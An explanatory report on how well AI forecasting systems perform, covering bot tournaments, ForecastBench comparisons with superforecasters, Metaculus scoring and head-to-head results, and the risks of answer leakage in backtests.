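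In the last step, Murphy's system normally caps its forecasts to keep them between 2% and 98%, which would leave Norhaven's 86% unchanged. Under the log score, raising a forecast from 98% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.02 if the event happens and worsens it by 3.0 if it doesn't. The cap therefore improves the average score if more than about one in 160 of the system's 99.9% forecasts turns out wrong. A system that makes occasional gross errors can easily exceed that rate. A more reliable system would score slightly worse with the cap.

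### What bot makers report

Metaculus surveys the people who enter its bot tournaments and compares their methods with their results. It received 39 responses for fall 2025, 29 of them from prize winners. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* covers the spring 2026 survey, which 58 bot makers answered. Forty-eight of them had entered the main tournament. The correlations between methods and results use at most 42 bots, all of which had answered at least 100 questions.

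| Practice | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research sources | correlation with score 0.42 | 0.19 |
| More model calls per question | winners averaged about 28, non-winners 7 | 0.20 |
| Capping forecasts | 0.48 among prize winners | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | 0.38 among prize winners | 0.02 |

Capping and base rates correlated with better performance in fall, but barely in spring. The two surveys aren't quite comparable, since the fall figures for these two features cover only prize winners, while the spring figures also include bots that won nothing. Research sources and model calls still correlated positively with performance in spring, but the evidence was weaker. Metaculus tested 33 features that season, and none was statistically significant after it adjusted for the number of tests. The strongest correlations were with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast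 (0.42), checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and collecting text directly from web pages (0.33).

These are correlations among volunteers, and prize winners are overrepresented because they had to answer the survey to collect their money. About 62% of the spring respondents in the analysis had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners. Makers also differ in skill and budget, so someone who pays for 28 model calls may have a better system in other ways.

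Such correlations can mislead. In the spring results, bots that combined several forecasts did slightly worse, with a correlation of −0.19, even though an average of several forecasts necessarily has a better Brier score than those forecasts have on average. The makers who combined forecasts may have started with weaker bots. For the same reason, base rates may be useful despite their near-zero correlation. One maker, whose bot gives the model a base rate before any news and limits how far the model can move from it, called base rates the most important part of the bot. Murphy found that supplying base rates made almost no difference to his system, because it could find better data by searching. An explicit base rate may therefore help most when the search is weak.

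### How these systems fail

Many of the worst forecasts come from ordinary software errors. A bot might read "2.4 million passengers" as 2.4 passengers, and good reasoning would not correct the forecast. Metaculus reports that nostreambot lost 80 points on one question because of a unit error, and about 150 points by missing ten questions. The winning bot in spring 2026 averaged about 19 points per question, so one 80-point mistake would cancel its gains from about four average questions.

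Other failures are harder to notice because the system still returns a plausible number. One bot maker added an expensive model that used up the daily budget in about four questions. After that, the bot entered 50% for every question without reporting a problem. The maker would have noticed this much sooner from a log of failed searches and model calls than from the scores.

Bots also treat open questions as settled. The Norhaven system might find the headline "Metro opens in February", conclude that the metro has already opened, and answer 99%. Metaculus tries to prevent this by stating in its own prompt that the resolution criteria have not yet been met. One entrant lost 90 points by leaving out that assumption.

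Bots can't read some web pages that people read easily. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes this problem from his work with Preseen. Its system could interpret Ethiopian election results in Amharic but sometimes failed on pages that rely on JavaScript. If Norhaven's transport authority announced a delay on such a page, the system might retrieve only the old press release. Taking screenshots, as GreeneiBot2 does, is one way around the problem.

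De Neufville also finds that forecasting systems sometimes misapply probability or rely too heavily on their own reasoning. Platt scaling can correct overconfidence that runs through all of a system's forecasts, but it adjusts every 97% forecast by the same amount, whether the forecast is based on the regulator's own announcement or a misread headline.

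## ForecastBench and the comparison with superforecasters

ForecastBench tests AI systems on events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this kind of test as the ideal way to evaluate a forecaster, but one that can take months or longer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, says no other AI benchmark includes a comparison with superforecasters.

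### The questions and the leaderboards

The institute releases 500 questions every two weeks. Half come from data series, such as economic statistics, share prices and records of political violence. A program creates these questions by inserting the latest figures into a template. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given 30-day period than its recent monthly average. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each data question, for dates between a week and ten years away.

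The other half come from four platforms where people bet or forecast: Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One question was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. In ForecastBench, these are all called market questions, although some of the platforms don't use money. The institute chooses the questions ten days before the forecasts are due and records that day's market price, meaning the crowd's probability.

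There are three leaderboards:

- The baseline board is for plain models, which get no tools and no market prices.
- The tournament board allows search, extra training, ensembles and anything else, and entrants see the recorded market price.
- The preliminary board shows early results on data questions only, typically about ten days after a system's first forecasts.

Systems join the tournament leaderboard after 50 days. Their overall score is the simple average of their scores on data questions and market questions.

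### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and the systems now competing with them have answered none of the same questions. Murphy estimates that question difficulty explains 62% of the variation in scores. ForecastBench adjusts for it as follows:

adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty of all questions

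For a market question, the difficulty is the market's Brier score, based on its price on the day forecasts were due. Suppose the market gave an event a 70% chance and it didn't happen, so the market scores 0.49. A forecaster who said 60% scores 0.36, which is poor but 0.13 better than the market. Adding the average difficulty puts the result back on the scale of an ordinary Brier score and doesn't affect the ranking.

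Data questions have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from everyone's scores. Its statistical model treats each score as the sum of an effect for the forecaster, an effect for the question, and chance. Forecasters who took part in several rounds make it possible to compare others who never answered the same questions. If the superforecasters beat an older AI model by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats the same model by 0.04 in 2026, the new system comes out 0.01 ahead. But an older model's knowledge goes out of date, which makes later questions look harder than they are. The institute therefore stops using a model to connect rounds a year after its training cutoff. Comparing new systems with the superforecasters now requires several models in sequence, and each step can add error.

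Since March 2026, the leaderboard has shown the Brier Index instead of the Brier score. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50. In *The Copier Line*, a critical analysis of the benchmark, Dominus (2026) works through the superforecasters' result on the 57 market questions that had resolved by August. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830, and the market had 0.1003. Subtracting the market's score from theirs gives −0.0173, and adding the average difficulty of 0.0769 gives 0.0596, which is an index of 75.6.

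This doesn't mean that they got 75.6% of the questions right. A forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would favor the correct outcome every time, but would have an index of only 51. The index also isn't strictly proper, since on a single question it measures the distance between forecast and outcome. Kučinskas and colleagues originally claimed that it was, and corrected the mistake after readers pointed it out. This makes little practical difference, because the institute averages hundreds of Brier scores before it applies the formula.

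A bigger problem is that index values from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the formula adds the average difficulty to everyone's score and that average had risen by 37%. The rise also affects percentage comparisons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* calculated in April that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters' (0.059 compared with 0.039). With August's average difficulty, the same gap of 0.02 would make the AI system's error about 33% larger.

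### From a clear lead to a tie

In the 2024 round, 39 superforecasters and 500 members of the public answered questions from a set of 200. Karger and colleagues scored each group's median forecast. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.122. Claude was given the crowd's forecasts on market questions. The best score for a model without those forecasts was 0.136.

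| Date | Questions | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | all | raw Brier score | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | all | adjusted Brier score | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| March 2026 | all | adjusted Brier score | 0.086 | 0.103 (Cassi and Grok 4.20) |
| March 2026 | all | Brier Index | 70.6 | 67.9 (Cassi and Grok 4.20) |
| April 2026 | market only | Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.8 |
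| August 2026 | market only | Brier Index | 75.6 | 76.6 (Cassi) |

By October 2025, the public's median forecast had dropped from second place to 22nd. Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through the best models' scores and projected that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In March 2026, a new projection gave a later date, May 2027.

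AI caught up with the superforecasters earlier than both central estimates. Systems matched them on data questions in May 2026. An entry from Cassi dated 10 May passed them on market questions on 29 June, 50 days later, which was the first day it could appear on the tournament board. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters in overall accuracy. It gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for Cassi's best system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

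Each p-value comes from a test of the hypothesis that a system is exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. If that were true for Cassi, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time. The result gives no good reason to think their accuracy differs, but it doesn't show that they are equally accurate, or that there is a 41% probability that they are. With few enough questions, even a novice would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster. The evidence for parity is weaker for xAI and Google DeepMind than for Cassi, because a one-sided p-value of 0.15 corresponds to a gap of about one standard error.

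On market questions, Dominus puts Cassi 0.0220 ahead of the market price, with a 95% interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403, and the superforecasters 0.0173 ahead of it, with an interval from 0.0016 to 0.0354. If the errors in these two estimates are unrelated, Cassi could plausibly be between 0.02 worse than the superforecasters and 0.03 better. In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, equated a gap of 0.017 in the overall score with about a year of AI progress. The results on market questions are therefore not yet precise enough to show whether Cassi is a year behind the superforecasters or a year ahead. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to decide in advance how small a difference counts as a tie, and then collect enough data to rule out a larger one.

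The institute itself lists several of these limits. Its announcement says that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age.

### The superforecasters of 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects most strongly to the age of the human forecasts. *Not So Fast*, which it published a week after the parity announcement, says that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. It adds that the superforecasters worked "largely alone" and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are essential to their method.

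The first part of that description is only partly right. Karger and colleagues ran the exercise over nine days, and about halfway through they let the superforecasters see and discuss one another's forecasts. But these conditions were still well short of their usual ones. On average, about eight superforecasters answered each question, while Good Judgment says it typically assigns at least 16 even to a basic commission and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. A full team would probably have done better, though nobody has measured by how much on these questions.

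When the Forecasting Research Institute posted its October results on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader argued that the comparison was unfair because it compared a single model with the median of a crowd. This is less of a problem now that Cassi combines several models and xAI averages eight forecasts. The difficulty adjustment could also disadvantage newer systems, because if prediction markets have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by 0.0173 is harder today.

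A new human round would settle much of this. The institute planned one for fall 2026 but doesn't appear to have published any results by early December. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), a 19 November Astral Codex Ten essay that draws on conversations with people at the institute, still cites the July announcement as evidence of parity. For now, the best evidence from people and machines answering the same questions at the same time comes from Metaculus, where *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten Pros and the ten best bots.

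### How much comes from the market price

On market questions, a system can do well by repeating the price it has been given. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched them exactly. Dominus compared ForecastBench's own runs of plain models with and without the price. The models' typical index rose from 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, to 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' own reasoning generally made the forecast worse.

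Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market price. After correction for the large number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better, including the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices. The comparison uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and somewhat more accurate. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than copying the older price would have.

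The finding that most entries lose to the market is solid, but the evidence that none beats it is weaker because the test could hardly have detected a single winner. To pass the correction alone, one of the 527 entries would need a p-value below about 0.0001 (0.05 divided by 527). Dominus calculated the p-values by resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times, which cannot produce a value below 0.0005, so a lone winner could not have passed however good it was.

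Without the correction, Cassi beats the market with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters beat it with a p-value of 0.017. Dominus considers it fair to use these two uncorrected results because other people had already singled out both forecasters. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose before they made any forecasts. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out for its high score on largely the same questions.

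Two other analyses also find that AI adds little to the market price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured how much a forecast improves the log score of someone who already knows the price. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, plain models added about 0.001, with no sign of improvement. The superforecasters added about 0.09, which is like raising the probability of what actually happened from 70% to 77%. The human figure comes from one round with 56 market questions, so it is very rough. Systems that do their own research seemed to add slightly more than plain models, but the evidence was fragile. Vaticinus Research also develops forecasting systems.

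Murphy compared a simple rule with the forecasts that Cassi, xAI and a third company, Lightning Rod, submitted in autumn 2025. The rule used the market price for market questions and a base rate for data questions. None of the three companies did significantly better than the rule overall. Murphy's own system did significantly better overall in a test on past events, but its lead over the rule on market questions alone was not significant.

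Using market prices is sensible for anyone who only wants an accurate forecast. In January, Cassi's system let a model reconsider whenever its forecast differed greatly from the market price, which improved its score by almost 0.01. But many questions that governments and companies care about have no market. A good score on ForecastBench's market questions is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast those, since part of the score came from market prices. ForecastBench could test this by having the best engineered systems forecast the same questions with and without access to prices.

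### Lucky entries and convenient questions

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster who expected that, with so many entries, some system would eventually beat the human score "by chance". If twenty systems were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and their results were independent, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would look significantly better at the 5% level. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one still ranked above them.

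Luck can explain which system is in first place, but it doesn't explain the overall trend well. Several companies using different methods have reached roughly the same level after two years of fairly steady improvement. By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard.

However, that board has only data questions, which suit machines. A model can look up a long series, calculate how often it rises over 30 days and repeat this hundreds of times. Good Judgment points out that developers also now know the templates and data sources and can prepare for them, which the superforecasters could not do in 2024. The institute agrees that language models may have an advantage on these questions and considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways.

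Cassi's lead on market questions is therefore more impressive than its results on data questions, but Good Judgment doubts that the two categories are very different. The institute's examples of market questions include whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases help greatly with both. Good Judgment's clients more often ask about unfamiliar political situations with little data, and they usually want a range of outcomes instead of a yes-or-no probability. The company says AI has not matched its superforecasters in client work, but it admits the sample is small, and it has an obvious commercial interest in the answer.

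This objection limits what parity means more than it undermines the result. The Cassi system probably does forecast about as well as the 2024 group on ForecastBench's mixture of questions. Its accuracy on the questions Good Judgment describes is unknown, because ForecastBench has no separate score for them.

### Other live benchmarks

Several other benchmarks automatically collect questions about future events. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares some of them with its own benchmark, Prophet Arena. It reports that FutureX also uses live events but asks for an answer instead of a probability. FutureX can't reward calibration, because a system gets the same mark for an answer whether it is barely sure or almost certain.

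Prophet Arena scores models' probability forecasts on questions from prediction markets and adds 20 events a day. By October 2025, it had scored models on 1,367 events, many of which included dozens of yes-or-no questions. Every model receives the same news articles and market prices, so differences in their scores reflect how well they use information, not how well they find it. On ForecastBench's tournament board, a system can rank higher through better search, better reasoning or both.

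Prophet Arena also has models forecast the same event at several times before it resolves. Yang and colleagues found that as the outcome approached, models incorporated new information more slowly than markets did. The benchmark reports how much money a model would have made by betting on its forecasts, which directly tests whether they contain information that the market price doesn't reflect. Prophet Arena has no panel of human forecasters, so the market is its only human baseline.

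## Metaculus tournaments between bots and professional forecasters

ForecastBench compares forecasts by current AI systems with forecasts that people made in July 2024. Metaculus gives people and machines the same questions at the same time, so it can compare them without adjusting for question difficulty. In its tournament series, FutureEval, anyone can enter a bot, and a team of ten professional forecasters answers a random sample of the bots' questions.

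### How the tournaments work

The spring 2026 season ran from January to April, with 173 bots and a $50,000 prize pool. Metaculus released a question every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer each one. Metaculus later annulled 30 questions, which left 297. The Pros answered 99 of these.

The Pros had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots to keep them from copying. The bots answered in the last 90 minutes of the Pros' three days, so the news available to them was at least as recent.

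There are three types of question:

- Yes-or-no questions, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. It was.
- Multiple-choice questions, such as where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record. The correct option was second or third.
- Numeric questions, such as the average US price of regular gasoline in April 2026, which was $4.103 a gallon. Forecasters spread their probability over a range of values and score better the more of it they put near the right one.

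Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on questions that the Pros don't answer and taking the top ten. If it used the questions that both groups answer, it would partly select bots that had been lucky on them, and the comparison would overstate the bots' skill. The separate ranking avoids this bias but is imprecise. In spring, only six of the chosen ten were among the ten best bots on the shared questions, and a bot called cassi missed the team although it came fourth among the bots on those questions.

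For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. This protects the team from a large error by one member. If nine bots forecast about 15% and a software error makes the tenth forecast 99%, the median stays at about 15%, whereas the mean would be about 23%. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median for each option and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the members' distributions.

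### Peer scores and head-to-head scores

Metaculus scores forecasters relative to one another. On a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question,

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln pᵢ over the other forecasters)

where p is the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and each pᵢ is the probability that another forecaster gave to it. In FutureEval, the forecasts that count are those in place when the question closes. Here are the scores of three invented forecasters on a yes-or-no question:

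| Forecaster | Forecast | Peer score if yes | Peer score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 80% | 63.4 | −97.3 |
| Emil | 60% | 20.3 | 6.7 |
| Farah | 30% | −83.7 | 90.6 |

If the answer is yes, for example, Dana's score is 100 × (ln 0.8 − (ln 0.6 + ln 0.3)/2) = 63.4. The three scores always add up to zero, so one forecaster's gain is the others' loss. Emil's score is positive whether the answer is yes or no, because a bad miss lowers a log score more than a bold success raises it, and he avoids the bad miss. All three still expect to score best by reporting the probability they believe, since each one's score is their own log score minus a term they can't control.

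A peer score depends heavily on who else is competing. If a hundred careless bots joined, the scores of Dana, Emil and Farah would probably all rise even if their forecasts didn't change. An average score of 20 may therefore reflect quite different levels of skill in different tournaments.

The head-to-head score is a peer score with only two participants, the bot team and the Pro team:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability for what happened / Pro team's probability for it)

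A score of zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

### Six seasons

Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the Pros had beaten the bots in every comparison so far, and they won again in the summer. The table's last column converts each average into the probability that a bot team with that average would have given to the actual outcome if the Pros had given it 70%.

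| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1, calculated from the p-value | 70% |

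The gap seemed to widen over the first four seasons, even though language models were improving quickly. The intervals are wide enough that the true score could have been about −15 throughout, but Metaculus also suggested two reasons for a real decline. The 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots were bad at the multiple-choice and numeric questions that Metaculus added in 2025. The Pros were probably improving too. They had better AI tools for research, although those Metaculus asked said that learning to work as a team had helped more. Because the Pros used AI, their scores don't measure what people can do without it.

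The bots probably also improved during that year. Metaculus kept entering a simple bot based on GPT-4o, which came 4th in the first season and 82nd out of 96 in the fourth. Its prompt and news source changed slightly, so the comparison is imperfect, but a fall that large suggests that the other bots had improved.

The bot team gained 18.8 points between mid-2025 and spring 2026, about four standard errors, which is much too large to be luck. The change in the mixture of questions explains very little of the gain. Reweighting the bots' mid-2025 results by question type to match spring's mixture raises their average only from −20.0 to −18.7. Better models, better scaffolds and a larger field of bots to choose from probably all contributed.

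The two teams also disagreed less on individual questions. The standard deviation of the head-to-head score across questions, inferred from the intervals, fell from about 42 points in mid-2025 to about 18 in spring 2026.

### Why −0.26 is not a tie

Wilson, who reported the summer results for Metaculus, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.935. As with ForecastBench, a high p-value doesn't show that the two sides are equally accurate, because a gap of 0.26 points would also be unsurprising if either side were really three points ahead.

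The p-value can also be used to estimate the interval in the table. A gap of 0.26 with a p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points and a 95% interval from about −6.6 to 6.1. This is wider than the spring interval, so the summer result rules out fewer possible gaps even though the score is closer to zero.

If Metaculus had decided beforehand to count any gap under five points as a tie, the spring result would have just qualified, because its whole interval lies between −5 and 5, but the summer result would not have. Five points is roughly the difference between assigning a probability of 70% and one of 66.6% to the outcome that occurred. That difference would hardly matter for most decisions but could matter a great deal to a trader.

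Combining the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an average of about −1.0 and an interval from −4.1 to 2.1. This assumes the spring and summer teams were equally skilled, which is consistent with Wilson's comparison of the two seasons (p = 0.784). The best bots are therefore probably close to the Pros, and they could be slightly worse or slightly better. If the true gap were 1.25 points and scores varied as they did in spring, the Pros would have to answer about 840 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. At 99 questions a season, that would take more than eight seasons, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

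The Pros and the bots nearly tied on average in spring, but the Pros did better on 64% of the questions. That would happen less than 1% of the time if each team were equally likely to win any given question, so the two teams weren't simply making the same forecasts. When the bots won, it was often by a larger margin. Bolder forecasts by the Pros could produce this pattern. Suppose the Pros give an event a 5% chance and the bots give it 8%. The bots lose 3.2 points if the event doesn't happen and gain 47 if it does. The Pros would win the great majority of such questions, but the teams would come out level overall if about 6% of the events happened.

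### Individual Pros and individual bots

In mid-2025, all ten Pros placed above every bot on the shared questions. In spring 2026, Pros took the top nine places, and the bots GreeneiBot2 and Preseen-Atlas came tenth and eleventh, ahead of one Pro. In summer, Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten.

In the spring ranking, nine Pros each beat every bot, but the team of ten Pros did not easily beat the team of ten bots. This is probably because the Pros could read one another's forecasts and arguments before submitting their own, so their individual scores already included some of the benefit of working in a group. The bots worked separately, and combining them helped a lot. The top bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while the ten-bot team scored −1.25. If this explanation is right, the team comparison is fairer, because the individual ranking compares partly pooled human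 forecasts with unpooled bot forecasts.

The rankings also use total scores, so a bot that crashes and misses questions ranks lower. Preseen-Chestnut's average of 23.2 points in spring would have put it fifth, between the fourth and fifth Pros, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished fifteenth. Ranking by totals is sensible because a high average over a few questions can easily be due to luck, though it measures reliability as well as judgment.

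Exact ranks mean little. The top Pro averaged 25.3 and GreeneiBot2 averaged 20.5, but their 95% intervals overlap substantially. With this many competitors, some are bound to be ranked in the wrong order.

### Question types and larger teams

| Question type | Bots' score, April–June 2025 | Bots' score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

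In spring, the bots beat the Pros on numeric questions and did worst on multiple-choice ones, but these results come from only 27 numeric and 9 multiple-choice questions. A single bad forecast could have produced most of the multiple-choice deficit. The improvement on yes-or-no questions is based on more data, with 55 questions in the earlier season and 63 in the later one.

The numeric result also needs care because the format can favour bots. When the answer has to be a whole number, a bot can put all its probability on whole numbers. People set their distributions by clicking on a screen and can't easily do this, so the bot scores better without having better information. Metaculus moves such questions to a different format when it notices this. Its software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range. This rule applies to people too, but it spares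 bots the penalty for their worst errors.

Only carefully selected bots nearly tied with the Pros. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, while the ten best scored −0.26. The ten best bots in the summer of 2024 scored about the same as the larger team, though on different questions and against a less practised Pro team. An AI forecaster picked at random in 2026 probably wouldn't perform like a Pro.

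### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest in which people and bots compete as individuals on one leaderboard. Metaculus holds it every season and releases new questions each week, about fifty in total. Questions have included who would win Nepal's elections and whether the US would attack Iran, according to Astral Codex Ten. The fall 2026 Cup has a prize pool of $5,000 (Metaculus, 2026).

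A high rank among all entrants in a Metaculus tournament is less impressive than it sounds, because most entrants answer only some of the questions. Metaculus counted 1,130 participants in spring 2026, but only 54 of them forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants but in the lower half of those 54.

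In spring, people took the first two places and Preseen's system came third. Astral Codex Ten concluded that people and AI were realistically in a "statistical dead heat". In summer, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the Cup before. Alexander then cited the Cup as evidence that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance.

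A win over fifty questions is weak evidence for that. On the questions that GreeneiBot2 shared with the Pros in spring, its peer score had a standard deviation of about 30 points. If scores in the Cup vary by a similar amount, luck typically moves a fifty-question total by 30 × √50, or about 210 points. The leading totals are much closer together. De Neufville published a snapshot of the summer leaderboard from 20 August, in which a bot called laertes led with 661 points, the person in second place had 621, and the bot in fifth had 533. Another fifty questions could easily have changed their order.

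The number of entrants adds to the problem. If forty serious competitors were equally skilled and ten of them were AI systems, an AI would win one season in four by luck alone, and the chance of at least one AI win over four seasons would be 68%. AI systems would take the top two places in about 6% of seasons. The summer result is better evidence than a single win would have been, but it doesn't show that the winning system is better than the best people, or even that it is the best AI system.

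The rest of the leaderboard is more informative. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, which one lucky bot can't explain. But their luck may have been correlated, since many bots use the same underlying models. Among the bot makers who answered Metaculus' survey about the spring bot tournament, all of the top ten used a recent version of GPT-5. If that model happened to favor the correct outcome on a few surprising events, several bots would have risen in the rankings together.

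The fall Cup runs until 1 January 2027, so it has no winner yet. If an AI system finished near the top for a second consecutive season, that would be much stronger evidence of skill than the summer win, because the same entrant is unlikely to be that lucky twice.

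## Testing on past events and how answers leak in

The Metaculus Cup produces about fifty scored questions a season, so a developer who changes a bot's prompt may wait months to learn whether the change helped. By then the questions, the news and the rival bots will have changed too, and the developer can't rerun the season with the old prompt to compare. Many developers therefore also run backtests, in which a system forecasts events whose outcomes are already known, using only information from before those events.

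FutureSearch built a benchmark called Bench to the Future for this purpose. One pass over 1,907 questions from its third edition took hours and cost about $2,000. A backtest can also hold everything constant except the thing being tested. When FutureSearch moved GPT-5.5 from FutureSearch's own scaffold to the model maker's, the score improved by 0.009 and the cost roughly quadrupled. The same change made no significant difference to Claude Opus 4.8 at a comparable setting. A live tournament could hardly have detected this. Even with about 1,800 shared questions, the margin of error on the gap between two systems was about ±0.003, and halving it would take four times as many questions.

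*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark's first edition gave results comparable to live forecasting. But a team that keeps tuning its system on the same past questions can fit it to the quirks of those questions, so FutureSearch treats live contests as the final test. FutureSearch's system leads FutureSearch's own benchmark. In live contests, FutureSearch lists the system as second of 284 in Metaculus' summer 2026 bot tournament and 19th of 506 on ForecastBench.

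### A sound backtest

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, describe an unusually thorough procedure. One of their 287 questions asks, as of 1 July 2026, whether the first estimate of UK economic growth in the second quarter would be above 0.6%. The quarter had ended by then, but the statistics office didn't publish the figure until 13 August. A system may use anything published before 1 July. Combined with the advice of Paleka, Goel and colleagues in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, the procedure has six steps:

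1. Choose a forecast date a few months after the knowledge cutoff of every model in the test. A date after the models' release is safer still.
2. Write the questions from information published before that date. Keep only those for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.
3. Collect web pages captured before the date, and rank search results using those pages alone.
4. If the system can also search the live web, have a separate model check whether each page's current text was public before the date. This reviewer should see neither the question nor the answer, and should withhold a page if in doubt.
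5. Block prediction-market sites, unless the test supplies market prices on purpose.
6. Score all systems on the same questions, and check what they read for leaks.

The fourth step loses some legitimate pages. The reviewer used by Wang and colleagues withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. A reviewer that knows the answer can also make past events look harder to predict than they were, by removing accurate forecasts and leaving inaccurate ones. The filter in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) rightly dropped the headline "Coventry 2-1 Leicester" from a question about that match. But it also withheld a genuine forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. *FutureSim* (2026) avoids live pages by disabling web search and giving agents only stored articles up to the simulated date,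 so agents can't see anything the archive missed.

Wang and colleagues don't fully meet the strictest version of these rules. Most of their models came out after 1 July 2026, and they wrote some questions with the outcomes visible. They argue that no model seems to have memorized the answers, because the best one had a Brier Index of only 55.0 without search, compared with 50 for always forecasting 50%. That rules out widespread memorization, but not memorization of a few answers. A model that had memorized 5% of the answers and forecast 50% on every other question would score only 51.3.

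Using a single forecast date creates another problem, because one event can affect the answers to many questions. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a system forecasting from September 2024 and asked about American politics in 2025. If it assumed that one candidate would win the presidential election, it would do very well or very badly on a large share of the questions. They recommend testing on several separate periods.

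### How the answers get in

Answers can leak in first through training data, because a model may know about events after its published cutoff. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 that its cutoff was November. The model then correctly described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, since press reports in October had discussed a possible visit.

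A stated cutoff can also be later than anything the model reliably remembers. Claude Opus 5 has a cutoff of May 2026, so its training period overlaps with the dates of the questions in Bench to the Future. FutureSearch asked the model about five events from May 2026, including the Kentucky Derby and Eurovision, and it got all five wrong. This is good evidence that it hadn't memorised the outcomes of the benchmark's later questions, most of which are more obscure. But FutureSearch admits that knowing the news of spring 2026 better may still have helped the model search.

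Pages that change after their stated date are a more common problem. Alur and colleagues searched for the company Tapestry with a date limit of 21 July 2024, and the search service returned a page with a live price display showing the share price from July 2025. Another search, about the chess player Arjun Erigaisi, returned a current Wikipedia article that included his results from later tournaments.

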